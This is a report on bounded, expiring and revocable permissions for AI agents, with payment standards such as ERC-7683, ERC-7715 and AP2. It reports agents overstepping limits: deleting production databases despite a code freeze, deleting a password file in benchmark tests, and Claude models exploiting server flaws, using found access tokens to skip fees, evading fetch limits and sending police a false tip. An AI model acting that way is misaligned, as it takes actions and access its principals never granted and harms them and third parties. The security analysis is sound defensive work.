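# Expiring, capped and revocable intents for AI agents

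## What is a bounded intent, and what would it replace?

A bounded intent is a permission for an AI agent to act for someone. It states one outcome the agent may bring about, a limit on what the agent may spend or use, a time when the permission expires, and a way to withdraw it sooner. The common alternative is a standing credential, which is a password, key or stored card that keeps working after the task is over, for anything the account behind it allows. People and companies now hand purchases, software deployments and signatures to agents, and security engineers, standards groups and governments are working out which form of permission should be the default.

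### Agents and the authority they carry

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, today usually a large language model, to plan and take actions through other software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, lists privileges among an agent's key attributes, meaning the permissions with which it reaches tools, users and other systems. Those permissions come from a principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. (Older computer-security writing uses the word the other way round. For Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a principal is whoever receives the authority.)

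A mandate is the authority a principal gives an agent for one task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines it, at minimum, as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. Before a machine can enforce a mandate, someone has to turn it into a grant, the technical record that carries authority, such as a token, a key, a signed message or a stored permission. A verifier outside the agent then decides whether the grant covers the action the agent has requested.

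Handing over a credential is a poor substitute for a bounded intent. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues give the example of a night club that admits anyone who knows a personal secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the member cannot later shut the friend out without changing it, and nobody at the door can tell which of the two came in. They call this impersonation, and reserve the word "delegation" for a permission that the owner can revoke separately and whose use the owner can trace. The same problems arise when an agent logs in with its principal's password.

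Standing authority is authority that stays in force after the task it was given for. One problem with it is that an agent's key can outlast the agent. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, points out that engineers designed service accounts for long-lived software such as payroll systems, often with broad permissions and keys that they seldom change. An agent may finish its work in minutes, leaving a working key in memory or in a log file, where someone else can use it.

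Access can also be too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with an older kind of access token. The token gives the assistant access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two tools, both read-only. Any other tool it requests or uses is excess authority, meaning authority beyond what the task needs.

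### Two tickets, $500, Friday at 18:00

Suppose a principal wants an agent to buy two tickets to a specific concert for at most $500 by Friday at 18:00. With a standing credential, the agent gets the login and the saved card, and the principal's conditions exist only as text in its instructions. If the agent misreads them, or a malicious web page causes it to ignore them, the card still works. With a bounded intent, the conditions go into a record that the ticket seller or the payment service can check, so a purchase that violates them fails even if the agent attempts it. Payment firms have started to build such records. For example, the "open" mandates in the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* hold a user's constraints and budget for purchases that an agent makes alone.

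The record in the ticket example combines four limits, and they guard against different things.

Scope is the set of operations and objects that a grant covers, here the purchase of two tickets for one concert. It reduces the risk that the agent does the wrong thing, such as buying gift vouchers. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes two tests. Ordinary access control checks whether a party may perform an action, and an intent adds a check on whether the action is relevant to the declared task. The person who starts the session declares the intent in advance, listing the permitted resources and actions and any explicit prohibitions, and the agent cannot change it. The system also rejects any intent that exceeds existing permissions, so declaring an intent can narrow an agent's authority but never widen it. For example, the agent can buy only the two tickets even if the principal's account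 can also buy season passes.

A cap is an upper limit on money, quantity or number of uses. The example caps spending at $500 and quantity at two tickets. A cap reduces the size of a loss whatever its cause, even when nobody has noticed that something is wrong.

Expiry is the time after which a grant automatically becomes void, which ends authority that people have forgotten about. Without it, a grant for a concert in June still works in December. Saltzer and Schroeder long ago described passwords with an expiry date or a usage count, so that a stolen one would soon lose its value. Expiry also reduces the number of revocations a verifier has to store, because, as Bucci and colleagues note, it can delete the record of a revoked grant once the grant has expired.

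Revocation is the withdrawal of a grant before it expires. It is the only one of the four that can respond to new information, such as that the friend cannot come or that the agent has begun to misbehave, but it depends on somebody noticing. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when an owner revokes access that someone is using, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, while cutting the user off may cause serious disruption. Parkinson and colleagues observe that revocation is not immediate, because the order takes time to spread, systems keep cached copies of tokens, and requests already under way still go through. Revocation limits loss only once it takes effect, which may be some time after the principal orders it.

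Agents also pass work to other agents, which calls for a further rule called attenuation. An agent may pass on a grant with less authority than it holds, but never more. If the ticket agent uses a second agent to compare seats, the second agent might be allowed to read prices but not to pay.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes much the same contents for such a record, and adds whether the holder may pass it on and which steps need approval. People will still say what they want in ordinary language, so software would have to translate that into a policy that a person can review. The record is also useful for auditing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) relays an argument from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that because an intent is declared before the action, an auditor can compare what the agent did with what it had permission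 to do. With a standing credential, the auditor has no declared intent to use for that comparison.

### How much a faulty agent can spend

The limits on money and time combine into a simple bound. Let C be what is left of the cap when a fault begins, and r the fastest rate at which the agent can spend. Let t be the time until the grant stops working, through expiry or effective revocation, whichever is sooner. Then:

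**loss ≤ the smaller of C and r × t**

The agent can spend at most r × t in time t, and the verifier refuses any payment that would take the total past the cap. The most the agent can spend is therefore the lower of r × t and the cap. Now suppose a fault makes the ticket agent buy over and over, spending $50 a minute.

| Limits in force | What stops the spending | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| $500 cap; revocation takes effect after 5 minutes | Revocation | $250 |
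| $500 cap; nobody notices | The cap, after 10 minutes | $500 |
| No cap and no expiry; someone notices after 48 hours | Revocation, at last | $144,000 |
| No cap; expiry 48 hours away; nobody notices | Expiry | $144,000 |

As the last row shows, if the fault begins on Wednesday at 18:00, the Friday deadline alone limits the loss no better than an unlimited credential left unwatched for two days. At this speed, the cap provides nearly all the protection, and revocation helps only if it takes effect within ten minutes. Expiry matters more for slow faults. An agent that leaks five cents a minute loses $144 over the same 48 hours and stays far below the cap. Expiry ends that loss, which would otherwise continue until it reached the cap or the principal stopped it.

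*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives a formal version of this for operations instead of dollars. If a credential has a time limit, the number of unauthorised operations after a revocation is at most the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. A limit of n uses caps that number at n, however fast the agent runs. In the paper's simulation, an agent running at 100 operations per time step performed 6,000 unauthorised operations with a credential that lasted 60 steps, 500 when a revocation order took 5 steps to arrive, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses. These results match the formulas exactly because the simulation is built on the same assumptions, so they confirm the arithmetic but are little evidence about deployed systems. The bound also applies to each grant separately, so five ticket agents with $500 each can lose $2,500 between them.

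The bound holds only if every payment passes through the verifier. If the agent can also find the principal's card number in an old email, a $500 cap on the grant does not limit what the agent spends with that card. Parkinson and colleagues similarly assume that no action in their own system can bypass the component that issues credentials, and they call this their most demanding assumption.

Losing money is also only one kind of harm. Parkinson and colleagues say their own bound, which covers the authority an agent holds over time, "limits exposure rather than harm", because a disclosure can happen in seconds. In their worked example, a hijacked coding agent with a limited budget of authority still gained read access to eight private repositories before the budget ran out. A separate rule kept it from publishing their contents by forbidding any session that had combined untrusted input with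 private data from writing to a public place. Similarly, a ticket-buying agent can stay inside every limit and still spend the full $500 on seats with a blocked view.

### Two kinds of commitment

All of this protects the principal. The ticket seller is in a different position, which is easy to miss because "commitment" can mean either the authority a principal gives an agent or the promise an agent makes to a counterparty. A counterparty is the merchant, service or other agent that the agent deals with for its principal.

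Suppose that on Thursday the agent finds two seats at $240 each and asks the seller to hold them until noon on Friday, promising to pay by then. The principal can withdraw the agent's mandate on Thursday evening. Whether that also cancels the promise is a separate question, because the seller may already have turned away other buyers. The agent could also make a promise it has no authority to keep, such as promising to pay on Saturday when its mandate ends at 18:00 on Friday.

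A seller who wants to rely on an agent needs to know whom it represents and how far its authority goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, assigns these to separate mechanisms: identity binding establishes who acts for whom, and delegation bounds the authority that passes to each agent. By reading a bounded intent, the seller can learn much of what they need to know about the extent of the agent's authority. They also learn that this authority may end, which is the feature the principal wanted.

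### Least privilege

The case for small grants predates AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in 1975 as the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless somebody has given a reason to grant it. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that lists only what it forbids tends to let something through and may go unseen. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings that a design needs a careful second look, rather than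 as absolute rules.

A bounded intent applies the principle of least privilege to time and quantity as well as to the kind of action. Silverlock gives an office-work example in which a grant lets one agent read three named database tables for the next ten minutes and denies everything undeclared. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly advise limiting entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, and replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. These proposals leave open how to identify the minimum permissions in advance, which is harder for an agent that works out its method as it goes than for conventional software.

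In May 2026 Singapore organised an international scientific meeting on AI safety, which led to a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report's companion volume on agents puts least privilege first among ten principles. Under that principle, an agent should have only the capabilities it needs for its current task and context, those capabilities should change as the task changes, and any increase should need explicit authorisation.

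The volume divides the work among three groups. Agent developers should attach permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's lasting identity, decide which actions to prohibit, and add checks before the agent uses a tool. Organisations that deploy agents should fit those permissions to their own setting, require fresh authorisation for anything outside them, and keep agents from running with excessive access to the host machine. Cloud platforms should supply the isolated environments needed to enforce these limits. The advice on least privilege calls for limits on the rate of tool use but mentions no spending cap, and it gives no task to the individual user who wants two concert tickets. It would largely bound the scope of that user's agent, but the $500 cap would still depend on someone else's product.

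Existing practice falls far short of even the 1975 version. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts and other identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

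## What has gone wrong when authority was open-ended?

Excess permissions do no harm until somebody uses them. Sometimes a thief uses authority that its owner granted for a good reason and then left in place. In more recent cases, the agent itself uses the excess permissions partway through a task that its principal requested. An expiry time can help against the thief but does very little against the agent.

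### Unlimited approvals on Ethereum

Ethereum is a public ledger on which people hold digital tokens and use programs to trade or lend them. Under ERC-20, the most widely used standard for these tokens, an owner can send an approval that lets one named program move up to a stated amount of one token out of the owner's account. The token's software records that amount, called the allowance, and reduces it as the program spends. An approval therefore has a cap but no expiry. The allowance stays until the program uses it up or the owner sends another transaction to set it to zero.

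Every approval costs the owner a fee, so applications began requesting unlimited approvals, which the owner would not have to repeat. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, counted 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to 31 July 2021. Of these, 60% were unlimited and another 23% were for sums so large that they were effectively unlimited. Only 1.8% set the amount to zero, which is how an owner revokes an approval.

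They then worked out how much a program could take from a given owner:

**amount at risk = the smaller of the allowance and the owner's balance**

An unlimited allowance always exposes the owner's whole balance, including tokens that arrive later. Wang and colleagues rated an owner as high risk if they had both a live allowance and a balance of the token, low risk if they had a live allowance but no balance, and no risk if they had no allowance. They applied this to three heavily used tokens, each meant to hold the value of one US dollar.

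| | USDT | USDC | DAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at high risk | 23.0% | 18.5% | 27.1% |
| Users at low risk | 74.6% | 79.2% | 66.0% |
| Users at no risk | 2.4% | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| All users | 1.06 million | 0.73 million | 0.32 million |

Across the three, 97% of users had a live allowance and 22% were classed as at high risk. Most of the 97% had nothing in the account to steal at the time. The 22% is the share of users who had something to lose, not the chance that they would lose it. It includes anyone with a dollar in the account and a small, capped allowance to an honest exchange. Both figures are for July 2021 and are no guide to exposure today.

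The built-in cap on approvals made little difference, which may be the more useful finding for the design of agents' mandates. A limit offers almost no protection if users have to ask for it on a screen that doesn't mention it. All 22 applications that Wang and colleagues examined requested an unlimited approval by default, and only two let the user change the amount. Of nine popular wallets, the programs in which owners confirm such requests, only three let the user change it. Two applications, Curve Finance and Yearn Finance, showed the user the size of the trade (10 USDT, for example) but then prepared an unlimited approval. The researchers defined good practice as approving tokens when needed and spending them promptly, and only 0.2% of the roughly 1.5 million patterns of approving and spending they examined met that standard.

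Thieves have exploited open-ended approvals. In February 2021 an attacker gained control of part of Furucombo, an honest application with a flaw in its setup, and took more than $15 million in tokens that users had approved it to move. If those users had approved only the amount of each trade, the allowance would have returned to zero after the trade. In December 2021 someone tampered with Badger's website so that visitors approved the attacker's own address, and users lost $120 million. Because the attacker wrote those approval requests, a cap would have helped only if the owner's wallet had set it.

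### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

OAuth is a standard that lets one application act in a person's account on another without learning the password. The application instead holds an access token, and often a refresh token that it can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

Customers of Salesloft, a sales software company, had connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to their records at Salesforce, a customer database provider. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens from that connection to copy those records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

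The chat agent did nothing wrong. The attacker held the same long-lived tokens, so Salesforce had no reason to treat the two differently. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker first counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a customer's database, then exported records in bulk and searched them for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. The attacker also had tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

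On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift. This cut off the attacker's access to Salesforce but could not recover the data the attacker had already copied.

An expiry would have been an awkward fit, because a company that puts a chat agent on its website wants it to work every day, so the task has no natural end. Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough on their own, since anyone with a working refresh token can get more. The connection could have had a narrower scope and a cap on how many records it could export. The attacker ran one query for up to 10,000 support cases at a time, which is a lot for a chat agent.

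### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts tools for building software, deleted a production database, the live one a business runs on. Snoeck recounts in *Capabilities Can't See Your Agent's Objective* that the database's owner, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. The agent had valid credentials that allowed it to write to the database. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records. The agent later produced a confession that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but text a model generates after the event is weak evidence of what went wrong.

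Snoeck's argument counts against bounded grants, or at least against relying on them. Snoeck contends that complaints about broad permissions miss the point, because an agent sometimes needs those permissions to do its job. A token can show that a caller may perform an action, but not that the action still serves the principal's original request, and a database write that is routine at one point can be ruinous an hour later.

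This is true of tokens as most systems issue them, but Replit is an odd example to support it. The task needed no writes to the production database during a code freeze, and nobody had to judge the agent's intentions to know that. Lemkin was in effect trying to revoke the agent's write access by talking to it, but its credential still allowed writes. If the freeze had made the credential read-only, the deletion would have failed.

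Snoeck's argument is stronger where the task does require write access. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent in the coding tool Cursor was running a migration and erased the production database, along with the backup stored on the same volume. A read-only grant would not have allowed the migration, but a grant that allowed changes to the database and barred deleting volumes might have saved the data. According to the account they cite, the deletion took nine seconds, which was too little time for anyone to revoke the agent's access.

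### How often coding agents overstep

Incidents like these show what can happen, but not how often. Qu and colleagues tried to measure how often agents take "overeager" actions on ordinary requests, with no attacker and no trick in the instructions. They count an action as overeager if the user has not authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of login keys.

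One test is a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks old but holds the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products in the illustration deleted the password file.

The full set has 500 such scenarios, and the researchers ran them about 7,500 times in total on four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) with six underlying models. They included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent could complete it while setting off fewer alarms than a scripted reckless one. They logged the agents' typed commands and the file edits they made with built-in tools, and used fixed rules to determine whether an agent had overstepped during a run.

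On average about 11% of runs did. The software around the model mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, 10.4% inside Gemini CLI, 5.4% inside Codex CLI and only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which is built to ask before it continues. Asking did not obviously cost much: OpenHands finished about 75% of its tasks, against 70% to 74% for the others. (The researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which may flatter it.)

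They also tested what happens when the user spells out the limits. For 76 scenarios they wrote two versions of the request, which differed only in whether they included a block of text stating what the agent had consent to do. In Claude Code, removing that block raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. Written limits therefore help, but they are still only instructions, and the agent using Sonnet overstepped in about three of the 76 runs that included them.

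The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they also varied other features of the requests, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A person who rechecked a sample of 50 runs found nothing the rules had missed, but about a quarter of the runs the rules had flagged were false alarms, all of one type, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. The gap between OpenHands and the other three products is harder to dismiss, because it appears with every model that all four ran.

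### Claude on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions on data that was behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

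The best-known case is a false tip to the police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a message claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms in general.

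Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in systems that list only what they forbid. Whoever wrote the instructions anticipated purchases and logins but not a tip line. If the mandate had instead stated the permitted outcome, the model could not have submitted a form unless the mandate allowed it.

The access-token cases are stranger, because Claude used authority that nobody had given it. In one, Claude Mythos 5 read the settings file behind a local government's property map and used working tokens it found there to send its own requests to the server. In another, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the usual fee. A limit on Claude's own mandate would have stopped this only if all its web traffic had to pass through a verifier. The agencies could have issued tokens that allowed only the requests needed to display the map or dashboard.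 Making those tokens expire quickly would probably have helped little, because a public page needs a working token for every visitor.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It considers the real-world impact minimal. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic has withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. The police tip is an exception. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police found the message in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, about ten weeks after Claude sent it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. This is a very blunt way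 to narrow scope, and it is notable because Anthropic could also have rewritten the instructions.

### What each limit would have changed

Nobody has rerun these incidents with tighter grants, so the answers below are judgements from the published facts. An expiry would have made no difference in any case where an agent did the damage itself. The agent misused its authority while it was still working on its task, so a deadline that let it finish the work would not have stopped the harm.

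Narrower scope would have helped in most of the cases if someone had known what limits to set. Those limits are easy to define for a code freeze but hard for the untidy folder. The agent must be able to delete files there to do its job, so a grant that protects the password file has to specify either that file or the files the agent may delete. To list the deletable files, the user would have to do most of the tidying first.

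| Case | Narrower scope | Cap | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furucombo: theft through existing approvals | Little help; the program had to be able to move tokens | **Yes**, if set to the size of each trade | **Yes**, for owners who had finished trading | Yes, if the owner acted before the theft |
| Badger: approvals sent to a thief | Yes, if the wallet allowed only known programs | Smaller loss, if the owner's wallet set it | Only if the thief waited | Only if the thief waited |
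| Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens | Smaller loss | Smaller loss, with a limit on exported records | Only if it also ended the refresh tokens | Ended access to Salesforce after 12 days; faster would have saved more |
| Replit: deletion during a code freeze | **Yes**, with read-only access | Perhaps, with a limit on deleted records | **No change**; live task | **Yes**, if the freeze had withdrawn write access |
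| PocketOS: deletion during a migration | Yes, with no power to delete volumes | Little help; one operation may have been enough | **No change**; live task | No; it took nine seconds |
| Coding agents in tests | Yes, where the user could list the files | Little help; one deletion can be enough | **No change**; live task | Only if someone was watching |
| Claude's false police tip | **Yes**, with no form submissions | No; it took one message | **No change**; live task | No; discovery took ten weeks |
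| Claude's use of tokens it found | Yes, on the agencies' tokens or on Claude's web access | Smaller loss, with a limit on queries | **No change**; live task | Only after someone noticed |

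## How do signed intents limit what an agent can spend?

An ERC-20 approval, the kind of permission that Furucombo's attacker exploited, specifies how much a program may take from an owner but not what the owner should get in return. In a signed intent, the user specifies both, and software releases the money only if the result matches. Ethereum developers built such systems for trading digital tokens, and Google has since designed one for agents that shop with cards and other payment methods.

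### One order, one acceptable result

Tokens sit on separate ledgers, called chains, and moving them between chains can take several steps through different services. An intent is a signed order that states what the user will give up and what must arrive. Specialist traders called solvers or fillers handle the steps. Ethereum's *EIP-7683*, better known as ERC-7683, proposes a common format for these orders.

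Suppose someone has 500 USDC on Ethereum and wants at least 498 USDC on another chain, Base, by 18:00. With the field names from the 2024 text, the order looks like this:

| Term | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gives up | `swapperInputs` | 500 USDC on Ethereum |
| What must arrive, and where | `swapperOutputs` | 498 USDC at the user's address on Base |
| One-time number | `nonce` | 42 |
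| Latest start | `initiateDeadline` | 17:50 |
| Latest delivery | `fillDeadline` | 18:00 |
| Program that settles the order | `settlementContract` | The trading service's contract on Ethereum |

The signed message goes out to solvers. One of them submits it to the settlement contract, which takes the user's 500 USDC into escrow. The solver then delivers tokens on Base by any route it chooses, and a settlement process pays the solver. A solver that delivers only 497 USDC, or delivers at 18:05, has not filled the order and is not paid. The one-time number stops anyone from submitting the same order twice.

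For a trade like this, a minimum result protects the user far better than a spending cap. A cap of 500 USDC still allows a loss of 500. If the order goes through on its terms, the user loses at most 2:

**greatest loss = value given up − smallest value accepted**

The formula works because a program can count both sides of the trade in the same unit. It also depends on sound settlement, and ERC-7683 leaves the settlement procedure to each service that uses the format.

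ERC-7683 also recommends, but does not require, a contract called Permit2, which lets one signature cover both the token transfer and the order. Permit2 allows the transfer only when that order starts, whereas a separate approval would leave the tokens exposed to a faulty or malicious settlement contract.

Services already use the format. Across' *ERC-7683*, a developer guide from a company that moves tokens between chains, explains how to submit an order with a delivery deadline and check whether a solver has filled it. But the field names have changed since 2024. Eco, which runs a similar service, uses `user` and `openDeadline` instead of the older `swapper` and `initiateDeadline`.

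### Ten dollars a day for a month

An order suits a single trade, but an agent that buys something every day would need a new signature each time, which makes the agent less useful. Two other Ethereum proposals deal with repeated spending. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines how an application asks a user's wallet for permission to spend, and *ERC-7710* defines how the application later uses that permission.

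MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, documentation for a widely used wallet, gives the example of a user who lets an application spend 10 USDC a day on ether, Ethereum's own currency, for a month. The application or agent first creates a session account, which holds no tokens and is used only to request and use permissions. It then asks the wallet for the allowance, and the wallet shows the user the amount, start time and period length in readable form. The user can refuse, approve or, if the request permits it, change the terms.

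To spend the money, the session account sends the proposed purchase and proof of its permission to the verifier, a contract called a delegation manager. The contract checks the permission and, if the purchase is allowed, instructs the user's own account to carry it out, so the agent never needs the key to that account.

If the allowance renews at a fixed hour, the most a faulty agent can spend is:

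**loss ≤ allowance per period × number of periods the fault touches**

A fault that starts at 23:59 and ends at 00:01 spans two days and can cost 20 USDC. Over a 31-day month the limit is 310 USDC. An ordinary approval for 310 USDC would have the same total but let the agent spend all of it in the first minute.

The standards permit this arrangement but don't require it. In ERC-7715 an expiry is an optional rule, and the draft's sample wallet supports no rules for ERC-20 token allowances, so an application could not attach an expiry to one. The draft also uses "attenuate" to mean that a wallet may reduce or increase the requested authority, although the word normally means only to reduce it. In one example, an application requests a fixed allowance with an expiry, and the wallet's reply contains an allowance 65,536 times as large and no expiry. Both amounts are trivial and this is probably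 careless drafting, but an agent still has to read the reply to stay within the authority it requested.

The two proposals also give different advice on how much to request. Isailovic and colleagues advise applications to request only the permissions they need, with a reasonable expiry. ERC-7710 promotes long-lived sessions that begin with a single signature, and it suggests that applications consider "retry logic with escalating permission requests" when a permission fails. An agent that followed this suggestion would respond to each refusal by asking for more.

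A newer draft on Ethereum's standards site covers wallets that AI agents operate. It requires an expiry and includes a function for revocation. It also requires a cap on each transaction, but a daily cap is optional and there is no lifetime cap. With a $500 cap per transaction and no daily cap, an agent could spend $5,000 in ten payments without breaking a rule.

### Cancelling can come too late

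A user can withdraw these grants early, but the proposals specify little about how. ERC-7715 defines a command, `wallet_revokeExecutionPermission`, but leaves enforcement to the wallet. ERC-7710 defines only a function for using a delegation, and mentions revocation as a feature of MetaMask's version. Solvers may already hold copies of a signed order that the user cannot take back, so to cancel the order, the user typically sends a transaction that makes its one-time number unusable.

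Ethereum processes transactions one after another, in batches called blocks. Suppose the user sends a cancellation at 14:00 and the agent sends a purchase two seconds later. Both wait for a block, and the purchase may go first, particularly if the agent offers a higher fee. The purchase is then valid, and the cancellation stops only later ones. ERC-7710 warns applications about the reverse case, where a delegation can pass a trial run but become invalid before the real transaction.

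A cap limits what the user can lose if a cancellation takes effect too late. With the daily allowance, the user can lose up to 10 USDC, or 20 if the delay runs across two days. With the cross-chain order, the user ends up with a trade they no longer wanted, but still receives at least 498 USDC.

ERC-7683, ERC-7710 and ERC-7715 were all still drafts in Ethereum's list of proposals in June 2026, so they could still change. Some wallets have added support anyway. MetaMask used to offer these permissions only in Flask, its separate build for developers, but its newer document, *Advanced Permissions*, lists support in version 13.23.0 or later of the wallet. TokenPocket's *EIP-7715 Account with Permissions* lists support only on BNB Chain, with Ethereum "coming soon".

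### How AP2 authorises a purchase

An Ethereum contract can verify that 498 USDC arrived, but not that a ticket seller put the right seats in a basket, so for ordinary shopping the merchant and the payment companies have to do the checking. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to organise those checks and has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for login standards, for further development.

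The current rules are in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. AP2 calls the signed record a "mandate", which this report has called a grant. An open mandate lists the conditions a purchase must meet, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker because the protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or elsewhere hijacks an agent. Conventional software must therefore do all the verification, even when the merchant also uses an agent. When the user will not be present for the purchase, verification works as follows.

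1. The agent drafts two open mandates from the user's request. The checkout mandate covers the goods and the payment mandate covers the money.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by conventional code with no language model, shows both mandates to the user. It confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and creates the signed mandates. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the matching private key.
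3. The user leaves. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that states the items and the price.
4. The agent creates a closed version of each mandate for this checkout and signs it with its private key. Both contain the checkout hash, a short code computed from the signed checkout. If anyone changes the seats or the price, the code no longer matches.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet company. The provider checks them against the user's conditions and supplies a payment token, a stand-in for the card that works only for this purchase.
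6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the items and the hash, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate before taking the money.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts that record success or an error.

If the user is present at the end, the agent doesn't need open mandates. The user looks at the finished basket and approves the closed mandates directly.

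The protection is weakest at the start, because the agent drafts the conditions that will later constrain it. If it turns "two tickets" into "five tickets", the trusted surface will accurately show five, and the user has to notice the error. The same company may supply both the agent and the trusted surface, and AP2 allows one company to play every role. The checks then give the user little protection from the company itself, though they still protect against its agent.

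A virtual card with a $500 limit is simpler, and the agent can use it with any merchant that takes cards. It limits the loss in much the same way, but the card issuer sees only a payment to a ticket seller and cannot tell two concert tickets from $500 of gift vouchers. AP2 makes it possible to distinguish these purchases if the merchant checks the basket.

### The two concert tickets in AP2

Written as AP2 mandates, with hashes and signatures left out, the principal's request for two concert tickets becomes:

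| Record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | `checkout.line_items` | Two items from a list of acceptable ticket codes |
| Open checkout mandate | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | The venue's box office |
| Open payment mandate | `payment.amount_range` | Maximum 50000, in US cents |
| Open payment mandate | `payment.allowed_payees` | The venue's box office |
| Open payment mandate | `payment.reference` | Hash of the open checkout mandate |
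| Both | `cnf` | The agent's public key |
| Both | `exp` | Friday, 18:00 |

On Thursday the agent finds two listed tickets at $240 each, and the box office signs a checkout for $480. The credential provider verifies that the payment is 48000 cents and goes to the right payee, then issues a token. The box office checks that the basket contains exactly two acceptable tickets and that the hash matches, then completes the sale.

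The purchase is rejected if the same two tickets carry a booking fee of $12.50 each, which brings the total to $505. The credential provider compares 50500 cents with the maximum of 50000, withholds the token and returns a receipt with an error. The agent can then look for cheaper seats.

The merchant can also reject a purchase. If the agent added $15 cancellation insurance as a separate item, the total would be only $495, but the basket would contain an item that isn't on any list. AP2 requires the items and quantities to match exactly, so the box office would have to refuse the purchase.

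Turning the request into mandates made it narrower. The principal never named a seller, and AP2 identifies goods by code, often the merchant's own stock number. Someone has to know those codes before the user signs. AP2's documentation gives a very similar example of an agent buying two concert tickets "as soon as they become available", but the seller may not have created any codes when the user signs. If the request isn't specific enough, the merchant can bring the user back to confirm the purchase.

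The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A developer who follows the example and writes 500 for $500 would set a limit of $5. That mistake would only block purchases, but the opposite one, writing an amount in cents when the system reads it as dollars, could make the limit a hundred times too high.

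### Repeat purchases, expiry and revocation

The $500 maximum in the table applies to each payment. A hijacked agent could find two pairs of tickets at $480 a pair, close the same open mandates twice and spend $960.

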